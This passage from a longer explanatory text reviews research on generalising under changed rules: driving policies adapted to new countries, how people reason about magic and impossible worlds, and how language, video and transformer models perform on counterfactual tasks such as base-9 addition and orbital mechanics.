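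All of this happened in a fairly simple simulation. The network received the exact positions of nearby cars and lanes, so it never had to recognise anything through a camera. It moved its car directly from one position to the next, without modelling tyres or brakes. All the Singapore scenarios came from a single district, and the practice scenes used the same roads as the test. In the main tests, the network also drove every other moving car, which favoured it. When the other cars followed recorded human paths, it succeeded less often, though still much more often than without adaptation. The recorded cars couldn't react to the network's car, so this test was somewhat unfair to the network.

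A high success rate also doesn't guarantee that the driving looks normal. A network trained only through self-play reached its goals 99% of the time, but its speeds and movements resembled those of Singapore's drivers less closely than NOMAD's did. The human drives from Boston therefore helped NOMAD drive more like people in Singapore, even though people in Boston drive on the other side of the road. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that maps don't capture local customs, and they don't claim that the adapted network is ready for real roads.

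### Reading the local handbook

A visitor can also learn the rules by reading them. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LLaDA, a system that does this with a language model. It starts with a plan in words (such as "turn right"), a description of the scene, and a note of anything unexpected (such as another driver honking). GPT-4 picks one or two keywords from this information, and the system searches the local driver's handbook for paragraphs that contain them. GPT-4 then uses these paragraphs to write a new plan.

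For example, a driver from San Francisco who plans to turn right at a red light in New York is told not to unless a sign permits it. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-4 couldn't give accurate local instructions without the handbook. The language model was trained on plenty of text about traffic in general, and the handbook supplies the local rules.

Li and colleagues tested whether people would find the instructions useful by showing 24 participants eight cases, along with the relevant local law. Participants judged that the instruction strictly followed the law in about 70% of answers, and that it was very or extremely useful in 83%. But none of them drove with the instructions, and three quarters came from the United States. People may also be poor judges of foreign rules. In one of the paper's examples, a driver on a German motorway is told to move to the right when an emergency vehicle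 approaches from behind. The driver's plan doesn't specify a lane, and in Germany drivers in the left-hand lane have to move to the left so that the emergency vehicle can pass between the lanes.

Li and colleagues also looked for dangerous advice in 50 examples each of stop signs, red lights, heavy rain and pedestrians crossing, and found none. But stopping at a red light is good advice in almost every country, so we can't learn much from this check about rules that differ.

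The researchers also tested LLaDA on self-driving cars by combining it with GPT-Driver, a planner based on a language model. They trained the planner on drives from Singapore and tested it on drives from Boston, comparing its planned path over the next three seconds with the human driver's path. LLaDA's guidelines reduced the average distance between the paths from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and the rate of collisions along the planned path from 0.58% to 0.56%. The paper reports these as improvements, but they are tiny, and there are no error bars to show whether they are more than chance.

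The test may have left little room for improvement. A car already in the right-hand lane will usually still be there three seconds later, whichever side its planner tends towards. The planner's errors also could not accumulate, because each plan started from the human driver's position. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, a car that drifted slightly to the wrong side had to continue from there, so small errors could grow into collisions.

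Wang and colleagues object that LLaDA can handle explicit rules but not the aspects of driving that depend on the shape of the road, which no handbook describes. Their mirroring experiment supports this, since correcting only the side of the road helped very little. But their method, NOMAD, would miss some of the rules in a handbook. Its reward includes no penalty for running a red light, so a network could learn to turn right on red in New York as long as it didn't hit anything. A car moving to a new country would need information about both the explicit rules and how the shape of the roads affects driving.

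LLaDA is also too slow to control a car directly, because it runs a large language model, and its advice can only be as accurate as the description of the scene it receives. It gives advice only when someone asks, and a visitor about to turn into the wrong lane usually doesn't realise that she needs to.

### Training in many cities

Zhu and colleagues instead trained a single network, AnyD, on drives from 11 cities and gave it a label for the city. The country, or here the city, is then an input rather than a hidden variable. The network also receives a camera image, the car's current speed, and a navigation command such as "turn left". It learns a list of numbers for each city and uses them to weight different features of the image. A wide right turn can then be correct in Singapore even if a similar-looking junction in Miami requires a tight one.

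In the test, the network predicted the path a human driver took over the next 2.5 seconds. Its average error across the 11 cities was 1.05, compared with 1.16 for a similar network that wasn't given the city and was trained without the special objectives. Adding only the city information gave nearly two thirds of this improvement.

Singapore is the most interesting case because it was the only city outside the United States and the only one where traffic keeps left. AnyD had an error of 1.03 there and the similar network 1.10, but two older methods that weren't given the city had errors of 1.01 and 1.02. So giving the network its location did not produce a clear advantage in the city where it should have mattered most. This may be because a picture of a Singapore street already shows which side people drive on. As with LLaDA, predicting a path over a few seconds from a human driver's position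 may also be too easy a test.

In a further test, the networks steered in CARLA, a driving simulator, and the test included left-hand traffic. AnyD's overall driving score was 0.50, compared with 0.36 for an earlier network without location information. Zhu and colleagues note that success rates were still low.

AnyD was not designed to drive zero-shot in a new country. The network learns a separate list of numbers for each city from drives in that city, so it would have none for a twelfth city. Even if that city were London, where traffic also keeps left, the network couldn't easily reuse what it learned from Singapore. Singapore is the only keep-left city in the training data, so its distinctive features, such as the side of the road, the width of the turns and the look of the buildings, always occur together. There is no way to tell from the data which of these London shares. Drives from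 other keep-left countries would help to separate them.

### Companies moving between countries

Companies that operate self-driving cars have practical experience of this problem, but much of the public evidence is their own account of it. Wayve, a company from Britain, where traffic keeps left, published a report in 2025 on driving in 500 cities. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, a large model can drive zero-shot in cities that are similar enough to its training data, but it still needs recordings of local drivers for cities with distinctly different traffic patterns. Wayve is describing its own product, but it does acknowledge this limit, which is roughly where one would expect it.

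In April 2025, Reuters reported that Waymo, an American company that began with right-hand traffic, was also about to collect local data in Tokyo, where traffic keeps left, with human drivers at the wheel. Wang and colleagues describe the expansion of services like Waymo's in general as gradual and city by city.

Collecting local data before launching a car service is sensible, but a smooth ride in Tokyo after such training would show only that the system can learn the local rules from examples. Testing how well it drives without those examples would require the results of its first drives in Japan, before any local training, including how often the human driver had to take over.

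## How people reason about physically impossible worlds

People reading a story about a world where gravity repels can't check their guesses by observation, because no such world exists and the author decides what happens next. Yet readers agree about much of what a story leaves unsaid, so they must keep many of the same beliefs when they give up the law that the story breaks.

### What readers carry into a story

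No story describes its world completely. Arthur Conan Doyle never tells us how many nostrils Sherlock Holmes has, but readers assume two. In *Truth in Fiction* (1978), the philosopher David Lewis explained this by comparing possible worlds. On his account, we consider the worlds in which someone tells the Holmes stories as known fact, and whatever holds in the ones most like ours is true in the stories. A world in which Holmes has three nostrils differs from ours more than the text requires, so it doesn't count. In 1980, the literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan proposed a similar rule, the *principle of minimal departure*, by which readers assume that a story's world is like the real one except where the text says otherwise. This is close to the assumption of localised change, with the changes given by the text.

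Readers can only carry over into a story what they believe about the real world, which may be false. Lewis discusses a Holmes story in which a murderer's snake climbs a bell rope, although a snake of its kind couldn't do so. If the story's world obeys real zoology, Holmes has got the case wrong. Lewis therefore offered a second version of his account, which fills in the story's world using what people in the author's community generally believed.

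When a story breaks a law of physics, it is hard to say which version of its world departs least from ours. If gravity had always repelled, matter would never have gathered into planets, and there would be no bowl of soup. If gravity began to repel this morning, the soup would rise, and so would the atmosphere. A reader who pictures soup on the ceiling of an otherwise ordinary kitchen has kept the familiar facts and applied the new law only to the things the story mentions. That is enough to follow the plot, but it isn't what would happen if the law changed.

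Readers also carry some real-world facts into a story more readily than others. Deena Weisberg and Joshua Goodstein studied this in *What belongs in a fictional world?* (2009). McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Judgments of effort for magical violations of intuitive physics*, summarise the study as finding that whether people think a real-world fact holds in a story depends on the type of fact and on how much the story's world differs from ours. Shtulman and Morgan (2017), in *The explanatory structure of unexplainable events*, cite it as one of several studies of which changes people prefer in fiction. People prefer a story in which Washington isn't the capital of the United States, or picking your nose isn't rude, to one in which two plus two isn't four or murder isn't wrong.

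Children reason about imaginary situations when they pretend. According to research that Shtulman and Morgan review, two-year-olds who "pour" tea from an empty pot into an empty cup understand that the pretend tea will spill if the cup tips over. Four-year-olds keep Batman's world separate from SpongeBob's and draw different conclusions about each.

Even stories about magic stay close to reality. Kelly and Keil examined the transformations in Ovid's *Metamorphoses* and Grimms' fairy tales and found that people turned into animals more often than expected, compared with more distant changes such as turning into lifeless objects.

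### Which spell is harder to learn?

Shtulman and Morgan tested whether people still apply ordinary causal knowledge when magic has made it irrelevant. They asked students to imagine the curriculum at Hogwarts, Harry Potter's school, and say which of two spells would be harder to learn. Both spells in a pair broke the same physical law; for example, one made a basketball float and the other a bowling ball. Heavier things are harder to lift by hand, but a spell that makes objects float without support has no obvious reason to depend on weight.

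There were 18 pairs of spells, six each from physics, biology and psychology. The first study had 64 participants. Half had to choose the more difficult spell in each pair, and they picked the one that would be harder by ordinary standards 85% of the time for physics, 86% for biology and 82% for psychology. The other half could also answer "equally difficult", and they picked that spell 57%, 72% and 66% of the time.

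The averages hide large differences between pairs. The table shows how many people in each group picked the second spell as the harder one.

| Pair of spells | Had to choose | Could answer "equally difficult" |
|---|---|---|
| Teach a monkey arithmetic / calculus | 100% | 91% |
| Make a basketball / bowling ball float | 81% | 84% |
| Walk through a wall of wood / stone | 81% | 84% |
| Make a bush / tree invisible | 91% | 53% |
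| Shrink a chair / computer to half its size | 91% | 31% |
| Turn coal into silver / gold | 75% | 22% |
| Increase someone's memory / intelligence | 78% | 13% |

Most people who had to choose said that gold would be harder to make than silver, but few said so when they could call the spells equal. Some of the agreement in the first group therefore came from the question, which forced people to find a difference. The results for the bowling ball and the stone wall don't have this problem. (Shtulman and Morgan compare the second group's answers with a chance level of 33%, but this is a weak test, because someone who saw no difference would answer "equally difficult" rather than guess.)

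In a second study, 32 students explained their answers. Those who picked the expected spell mentioned the expected reason, such as weight, 96% of the time, compared with 19% for those who gave another answer.

Presenting the spells in pairs might have suggested that weight mattered. To check, Shtulman and Morgan gave 64 other students only one spell from each pair and asked them to rate its difficulty from 1 to 7. The more demanding spells still got higher average ratings: 4.1 against 3.4 in physics, 5.1 against 3.8 in biology and 4.4 against 3.2 in psychology.

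In another study, 133 students made up introductory, intermediate and advanced spells. One student's levitation course went from a pencil to a book to a person. Two judges who didn't know the intended order sorted each set of three by a property the students hadn't been told about, such as weight. The judges' order matched the student's for 90% of the levitation sets, compared with one in six expected by chance. For teleporting a package from Los Angeles, the judges sorted by distance and matched 96% of the time, even though a teleported package doesn't travel through the space between. Agreement was much lower for some other kinds of magic. It was 44% for spells that make someone like a food, which the judges sorted by how disgusting the food was.

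Thirty-two children aged four and five sorted the spells into easy ones for Harry and hard ones for his teacher, Dumbledore. Their choices matched the expected order 62% of the time in physics and 58% in biology and psychology, where guessing would give 50%. The effect was small but stronger in the older children.

Shtulman and Morgan explain these results by proposing that people's causal beliefs form a network. A spell that lets objects float cuts the link between support and staying up, but the link between weight and effort remains, so people keep using it. Shtulman and Morgan also consider a simpler explanation, that people compare each spell with the most similar real event. This works for making someone younger, since a teenager resembles an adult more than a child does. It works less well for walking through walls, because wood and stone resemble each other more than either resembles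 something people can walk through, such as water. No one has directly tested either explanation. Shtulman and Morgan suggest testing children who haven't yet learned that density affects floating, who should see no difference between a spell that makes clay float on water and one that does the same for lead.

There is no fact about how hard a spell is, so people's answers in these studies can be consistent but not correct. An author could decide that weight doesn't matter. In *The Empire Strikes Back*, Luke Skywalker can levitate stones but gives up on his spaceship. The audience shares his assumption that larger objects are harder to lift, until his teacher Yoda tells him that size makes no difference and lifts the ship himself. Ordinary rules are therefore a reasonable default in an unfamiliar world, but they can be wrong there.

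### Conjuring a frog

McCoy and Ullman compared spells that break different physical laws. They asked people in the United States to rank ten spells involving a frog by the effort each would take a wizard. Among the 195 people who passed an attention check, conjuring the frog into existence ranked as the hardest spell overall and turning it purple as the easiest, with levitating it a foot off the ground near the easy end. Individual rankings varied a good deal, though, and only 53% of people ranked conjuring as the hardest.

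In a second study, 340 people gave each spell a number of magic points, starting from ten points for turning a frog purple. One group rated the original spells, and the other rated larger versions, such as conjuring a cow or levitating the frog 100 feet. All the larger versions got more points, even though nobody saw both versions. Both groups gave conjuring about four times as many points as levitating. A preregistered third study with 479 people gave almost the same results.

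McCoy and Ullman argue that people didn't simply learn from books and films which spells are hard. People who reported little exposure to fantasy ranked the spells in nearly the same order as those who reported a lot, with a correlation between 0.96 and 0.98 in the first study. But a typical participant reported moderate exposure, and even people who rarely read fantasy have usually heard fairy tales. As McCoy and Ullman acknowledge, a better test would include people from other cultures.

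How children learn about objects may explain the order. Conjuring something or making it cease to exist violates the principle that objects persist, which infants grasp very early. Turning a frog into a mouse violates a principle they grasp somewhat later, that things don't change from one kind into another. Moving the frog or changing its colour violates neither principle, because it is still the same frog.

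In *Intuitions about magic track the development of intuitive physics*, Lewry, Curtis and colleagues (2021) tested this connection with magic tricks. In the first experiment, 319 adults rated how interesting they would find ten tricks. Each trick broke a principle taken from experiments in which infants look longer at events that seem impossible, such as a toy car that appears to have passed through a solid wall. The earlier infants show sensitivity to a principle, the more interesting adults tended to find a trick that broke it. The correlation between a trick's average rating and the age at which infants show this sensitivity was −0.59. In a second experiment with 350 people, it was −0.63 for nine of the tricks. In a third, the pattern was similar when people rated their surprise at the same events without any mention of magic.

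This is suggestive, but more participants can't make up for having only nine or ten tricks. With so few, correlations of this size could arise by chance about 7% of the time. Lewry and colleagues also used the relationship to predict the age at which infants learn a principle that no one had yet tested. They estimated 2.3 months, with a range from before birth to nearly seven months.

### A physics engine in the head

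One proposal about how people do this is that they run a mental simulation similar to a *physics engine*, the software that moves objects in a video game. The engine stores properties of each object, such as its position, speed and weight, and applies a few rules again and again to work out what happens next. For a falling ball with height h and upward speed v, a simple engine could repeat two steps:

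v ← v − g · Δt

h ← h + v · Δt,

where g is the strength of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and Δt is a short interval such as a hundredth of a second. A ball released a metre above the floor hits it after about 0.45 seconds.

Changing g to −9.8 is enough to make the engine simulate a world in which gravity repels. The ball rises and hits a ceiling 2.5 metres above the floor after about 0.55 seconds. The rule for collisions stays the same, so the ball bounces off the ceiling. If people have an engine like this and can adjust it, they could predict events that have zero probability in training. This would explain how a reader knows that soup would rise out of a bowl.

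The spell studies don't fit this proposal very well. Once an engine exempts an object from gravity, its weight no longer affects whether it floats, so a bowling ball should be as easy to levitate as a basketball. An engine can also create a frog as easily as it can change a frog's colour, yet people put these spells at opposite ends of the difficulty scale. McCoy and Ullman, who describe the physics engine as a promising model of how people understand ordinary physics, suggest that people estimate the force or effort a change would take in the real world. This explains the levitation results, since lifting a bowling ball by a metre takes roughly ten times as much energy as lifting a basketball. It doesn't explain conjuring, because no amount of ordinary effort will produce a frog from nothing. To judge spells like that, people also need some sense of which principles are more basic.

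A physics engine could not explain why people think it is harder to make someone forget his name than his phone number. Shtulman and Morgan found the same pattern in biology and psychology as in physics, so people either have several such engines or rely on a more general kind of causal knowledge.

People's judgments about ordinary physics also provide evidence against simulation. If someone estimates probabilities by running a mental simulation many times, she can't get more runs in which two events both happen than runs in which the first happens. But *Broken Physics*, a 2020 study by Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, found that people sometimes judge two physical events together to be more likely than one of them alone. People may still simulate some scenes, but they can't be getting all their answers this way.

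People in the spell studies could judge that a cow is harder to conjure than a frog just by comparing two familiar animals. None of the studies asked them to predict how something would move under an altered law. A direct test would show people a few seconds of film of a ball moving under unfamiliar gravity, stop the film, and ask where the ball will land.

### Impossible and inconceivable

Some descriptions give a reader nothing to simulate. A reader can work out what would follow from baking a cake inside a freezer, even if the cake needs magic to rise, but it's hard to say what would follow from baking one inside a sigh. Hu and colleagues call the second case inconceivable rather than impossible.

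Hu and colleagues wrote 70 phrases about everyday actions and gave each one a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. For "chilling a drink using", these were "ice", "snow", "fire" and "yesterday". In the first experiment, 149 participants saw every phrase with one of its four endings and labelled the result probable, improbable, impossible or nonsense. They agreed with the researchers on 96% of the probable phrases but only 55% of the improbable ones, with the impossible and inconceivable ones in between.

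Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. People labelled 24% of the impossible phrases as nonsense and 16% of the inconceivable ones as impossible. Some phrases could reasonably fit either category. For example, Hu and colleagues wrote "washing your hair with a rainbow" as an impossible event, but it might equally be a mistake about what sort of thing a rainbow is.

People might distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones in two ways. The difference could be one of kind. A program that calculates square roots can work on 45 but returns an error for the word "dog", and perhaps people similarly treat a cake inside a sigh as an action applied to the wrong type of thing. Alternatively, the difference could be one of degree, with people perhaps giving impossible events a probability below one in a million and inconceivable ones below one in a trillion.

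The second experiment tested the idea of thresholds by asking 50 people to rate how likely the events were. Probable events averaged 92.2 out of 100 and improbable ones 45.6, while impossible and inconceivable events were both near zero and statistically indistinguishable. Hu and colleagues conclude that people don't distinguish impossible from inconceivable events just by applying thresholds to how likely an event seems.

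But a slider from 0 to 100 measures tiny probabilities poorly. One in a million would be 0.0001 on this scale and one in a trillion would be 0.0000000001, and nobody can place a slider that precisely. People could therefore strongly sense that one event is far less likely than another without showing it in their ratings. Hu and colleagues suggest asking people to rank inconceivable events instead, which would avoid the problem.

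The third experiment used language models, which provide a much finer scale. Hu and colleagues measured each ending's *surprisal*,

S = −log P(ending | beginning),

averaged over the tokens in the ending. With natural logarithms, a one-token ending with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9, and one in a million has 13.8. Small probabilities that would be squeezed together at the end of a slider are therefore far apart on this scale.

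The researchers tested three sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They also added ungrammatical endings, such as "chilling a drink using onto". For all five models, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable, impossible, inconceivable and ungrammatical endings. The words in the inconceivable endings were more common in a large collection of text than those in the impossible endings, so word frequency alone should have given the inconceivable endings lower surprisal.

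Surprisal also predicted people's likelihood ratings across the four categories. It varied more than the ratings did within the impossible and inconceivable categories, but this may be partly because surprisal is logarithmic and people gave their ratings on a slider.

Hu and colleagues studied how these distinctions develop by examining ten saved versions of OLMo, another language model, from different points in its training. The model separated impossible from inconceivable endings before it separated improbable from impossible ones. Young children also tend to call improbable events impossible, so Hu and colleagues predict, though nobody had yet tested it, that children will recognise nonsense before they can reliably tell the improbable from the impossible.

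Text alone can therefore provide enough information to distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones. Hu and colleagues think the explanation most consistent with their data is that language models do this using patterns in language, while people use something like the error in the square-root program, but they had no direct evidence for either. A model that gives a low probability to "a cake inside a freezer" hasn't predicted what would happen to the cake, and neither had the people who labelled it impossible. Researchers have separately tested whether language models can reason correctly under altered laws.

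### Walking through a wormhole

Virtual reality lets researchers put people in an impossible world and measure what they do. In *Wormholes in virtual space*, Warren, Rothman and colleagues built a virtual hedge maze that people explored by walking around a room 12 metres across while wearing a headset. The maze had a home location and eight objects, including a cactus and a bookcase. One version also had two *wormholes*. When someone crossed an invisible line in certain corridors, the software instantly rotated the maze around her by 90°, which put her in a different corridor 6 or 10 metres away. The view was the same on both sides of the line, so she didn't see the change.

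No flat map of this maze can be correct. Someone could walk from home to the cactus, return home, visit the bookcase, go through a wormhole and reach the cactus again in a different part of the room.

Twenty people learned the wormhole maze and 19 learned an ordinary version. They explored for eight minutes, then practised walking from home to each object until they could find it within 30 seconds. The two groups needed about the same practice, 1.8 attempts per object with wormholes and 1.6 without. In the test, half of each group had to walk from one object to another along the corridors. Those in the wormhole maze took the shorter route through a wormhole 84% of the time, and their walks were about half as long as those in the ordinary maze.

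The other half walked to one object, then the hedges disappeared and they had to walk straight to where they remembered another object being. In the ordinary maze, their average direction was only 4° off for objects near where the wormholes would have been. In the wormhole maze, it was 37° off, towards where the object would be for someone who had come through the wormhole. If they had gone entirely by the wormhole, they would have been 45° off. Individual attempts varied by around 30° in both mazes, so even people in the ordinary maze had only a rough idea of the direction.

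The shortcuts also contradicted each other. The direction from the cactus to the bookcase should be exactly opposite to the direction from the bookcase to the cactus. Such pairs of shortcuts were off by about 9° on average in the ordinary maze, but by 75° in the wormhole maze. A single distorted map can't explain this, because it would still put each object in one place.

None of the 20 people in the wormhole maze noticed anything impossible. They didn't mention the wormholes or any other oddity when the researchers asked for their impressions, and those asked to sketch the maze drew ordinary maps without crossing paths. In a second experiment, 11 people took shortcuts to groups of three neighbouring objects, and in 66% of cases they reversed the order of two of the objects. One of the 11 mentioned "wrinkles" in the maze, and the other ten noticed nothing unusual.

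Warren and colleagues conclude that people store a *labelled graph*, a network of places joined by paths, with a rough length for each path and a rough angle at each junction. Suppose the cactus and the bookcase are each 4 metres from home, in directions 90° apart. On a flat map, they must be about 5.7 metres from each other. If a wormhole makes the walk between them only 2 metres, a map would contain a contradiction, but a graph can store 4, 4 and 2 beside the three paths. People keep track of their position as they walk, which could reveal the problem, but Warren and colleagues suggest that when people recognise the cactus, they reset their sense of position to match it and discard the evidence.

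Muryy and Glennerster also found that people chose good routes but judged directions poorly. In *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* (2021), 14 participants learned mazes with zero, one or three wormholes. The wormholes lengthened corridors instead of shortening them, so a corridor could cross its own path without a junction. Participants usually found the shortest route between targets, although with three wormholes they often got lost and walked in loops. In *Pointing errors in non-metric virtual environments*, the same people pointed to targets that were out of sight and made gross errors in the impossible mazes.

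In the ordinary mazes, people who walked efficient routes also tended to point accurately, with a correlation of 0.43 between the two kinds of error. In the mazes with wormholes, the correlation was close to zero. This is hard to explain if people used one map for both tasks.

Muryy and Glennerster also compared two explanations of how people chose between corridors. One assumes that they estimate the distance to the target each way and usually take the shorter. The other assumes that they repeat choices that led to the target before. For example, suppose someone at a junction has three options, each with a probability of 1/3, and the first leads her to the target. With a learning rate of 0.7, its probability becomes

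(1/3 + 0.7) / (1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.61,

and the other two fall to about 0.20 each. After another success, it rises to 0.77.

Distance explained people's choices better than past success did in the ordinary mazes, but the reverse was true in the mazes with three wormholes. So people seem to have relied more on habit when the layout became harder to understand. But the mazes with wormholes also had longer corridors with more turns, and Muryy and Glennerster point out that a complicated but possible maze might have the same effect. They don't report whether their participants noticed that the mazes were impossible, but they predict that people would struggle to tell an impossible maze from a merely complicated one.

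The wormholes broke a basic law of space but left almost everything else unchanged. Each corridor always led to the same objects, and participants could learn the routes by walking them. They had been through the wormholes several times before the test, so choosing a route that used one was not a zero-shot task. The shortcuts were closer to a zero-shot task because participants had never walked them, and their knowledge of these turned out to be inconsistent.

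People coped with the broken law because they didn't need it to find their way along the corridors. Someone who insisted on a consistent map would have found the contradiction, and might then have worked out where the wormholes led and corrected her shortcuts, but the participants who noticed nothing had no reason to try.

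## How AI systems perform when the rules are changed

A *changed-rule task* requires the same skill as a familiar task but changes one of its rules. A system that has learned the skill in a general form should do about as well as before, whereas one that has learned only the familiar version should do worse. Arithmetic, chess and programming are convenient for such tests because a researcher can change one rule and still work out the right answer. There may be no right answer to a question such as what soup would do if gravity repelled.

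In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. Addition works as it does in base 10, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62, you start with the right-hand column, where 7 + 2 makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1 again, which gives 100. (In base 10, the same sum is 25 + 56 = 81.) Someone who ignores the change of base will answer 89.

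A wrong answer might mean only that the system didn't understand the changed rule. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, therefore added a *comprehension check*, an easier question whose answer depends on which rule is in force. For base 9, they asked which whole number follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20, because base 9 has no digit 9.

They tested four language models on 11 tasks. The table shows some results for GPT-4, the best of the four, when they told it to think step by step.

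| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule: correct | Changed rule: correct | Check: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a Python program does | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Say whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | Numbers on the cards must be mixed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
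| Give the positions of objects | North and south are swapped | 98.0% | 71.0% | 100% |

Half of the openings in the chess task were legal, so GPT-4's accuracy of 53.6% is hardly better than guessing, even though it always correctly identified where the knights and bishops started. In base 9, it made too few mistakes on the check to explain its mistakes in addition. If it had got each of the two columns right 90% of the time, it would have got about 81% of the sums right.

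GPT-4 may have memorised many ordinary sums of two-digit numbers, since there are only 8,100 of them. But there are 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers, so only a small fraction can have appeared in its training text. It still got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10, compared with 14.6% in base 9. This suggests that it had a fairly general method for base 10 but could not apply it reliably with a different carrying rule.

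With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums in base 8 rose from 60.2% to 97.3%. In base 9, accuracy was 48.1% with one example and 88.4% with 16. The examples meant that the test was no longer zero-shot, but the rapid improvement in base 8 suggests that the model already had most of the ability it needed. Base 8 is common in computing, and Wu and colleagues found that all four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in the rarer bases 9 and 11.

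Wu and colleagues didn't test people, but they suspect that people would also do worse with an unfamiliar rule if rushed, and could apply it correctly given enough time. This is plausible for base 9, although many adults would first need someone to explain what base 9 is.

### Later language models

GPT-4's scores from 2023 do not show how current models perform. Some newer benchmarks are related, but they don't repeat Wu and colleagues' tasks, so they can't show how far the gap has narrowed.

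In base-9 addition, the prompt states the new rule. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests the harder skill of inferring a hidden condition from what happened, then working out what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input and doubles the result, and an input of 3 gave 10. The hidden number must be 2, so an input of 4 would have given 12. Two models trained to reason at length, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, were almost perfect on coding questions that required only the second step, but scored under half on questions that required both.

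*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six newer models on open-ended questions about what would follow from a changed premise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine the consequences. Low scores on open-ended questions are harder to interpret than low scores in arithmetic, because several answers can be defensible. A model could reason sensibly from the premise and still lose points for leaving out a consequence.

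### Balls that move too fast

Outsiders can't tell which of these tasks, if any, had zero probability in the models' training. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* by training their own video models on simulated films. They used an existing program to compress the frames, but the part that predicts motion learned only from the simulations. They kept the ordinary physical laws and tested whether the models had learned them in a form that works outside the training data.

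In the simplest films, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and had to generate the rest. When the ball's speed and size were within the training range, the largest model in the main comparison, trained on three million films, had an average speed error of 0.012. Measuring speed from the films produced an error of 0.010 by itself, so the model was almost perfect. Outside the training range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as large.

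More films and larger models reduced the error within the training range but had no consistent effect outside it. A medium-sized model's error outside that range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 films, 0.328 after 300,000, and 0.358 after three million. The French driving video had the same limit.

The models seemed to copy the most similar training films instead of applying a general rule. In one experiment, the training films showed only red balls and blue squares. When test films began with a blue ball or a red square, the model turned the blue ball into a blue square and the red square into a red ball. It did this in all 1,400 tests. In another experiment, the model trained on fast balls moving left or right. When it saw a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction, which no ball had done in training.

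Models made similar mistakes between training examples as well as beyond them. After training on speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4, a model tended to speed up or slow down balls with intermediate speeds until they resembled one group or the other. The intermediate speeds are inside the convex hull of the training speeds, so being inside the hull didn't guarantee success even with a single variable. When Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap, the model handled most of the missing speeds.

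New combinations of objects were easier to learn. Kang and colleagues made films in which a red ball and four other objects fell and collided. They chose the four from eight types, such as bars, jars and sticks, which gives 70 possible combinations. They kept ten of these for testing and asked people to judge whether the generated films were physically plausible.

| Combinations in training | Implausible films, familiar combinations | Implausible films, new combinations |
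|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

Even the six combinations in the smallest training set included every pair of object types. A model that learned how each pair interacts and applied these rules one collision at a time would have had the information it needed for the new combinations, just as the café's prices for orders with at most two extras determine the rest. But two thirds of the films from the model trained on this set were implausible. Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement with larger training sets mainly to variety, but those sets contained more films as well as more combinations, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of quantity and variety.

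Their models were small compared with commercial video generators and learned from very simple films, so the exact error rates wouldn't apply to those generators. But *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that current video models capture regularities that correlate with physics, such as objects falling, but don't enforce physical laws.

### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict familiar events almost perfectly without learning the law behind them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the path of each planet as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these paths with a force,

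F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. Both descriptions predict the same orbits, but only Newton's makes it easy to work out what would happen if gravity weakened differently with distance. Under most other laws, planets wouldn't move in closed ellipses at all.

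In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which description of planetary motion a transformer had learned. They trained it on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun, until its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already used Newton's law to predict orbits should have learned this easily.

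To see what it had learned, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to match a set of numbers. They applied it to the network's predicted forces in five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)),

which doesn't contain the distance, so moving a planet twice as far from the sun would make no difference. Two of the other formulas didn't contain the distance either. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time, so the search program wasn't to blame.

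A network that knows only how to continue an ellipse can still predict orbits correctly, because ellipses and forces fit the same orbits. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, a task for which knowing the legal moves is enough. The networks almost always chose legal moves, but when one was trained further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves.

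A transformer can avoid the failure with orbits if it is trained differently. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa and colleagues' network represented space poorly. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training and limited the network's input to the last few positions, it developed an internal representation of Newtonian forces. When given a long history of positions, it fitted ellipses instead. So the inductive bias determined which of two equally accurate rules the network learned.

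### Experiments on altered laws

Newton's law appears in the text language models are trained on, so asking for it wouldn't show whether they could discover a law. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests them on altered versions of known physical laws. The model has to choose experiments, look at the results and propose an equation.

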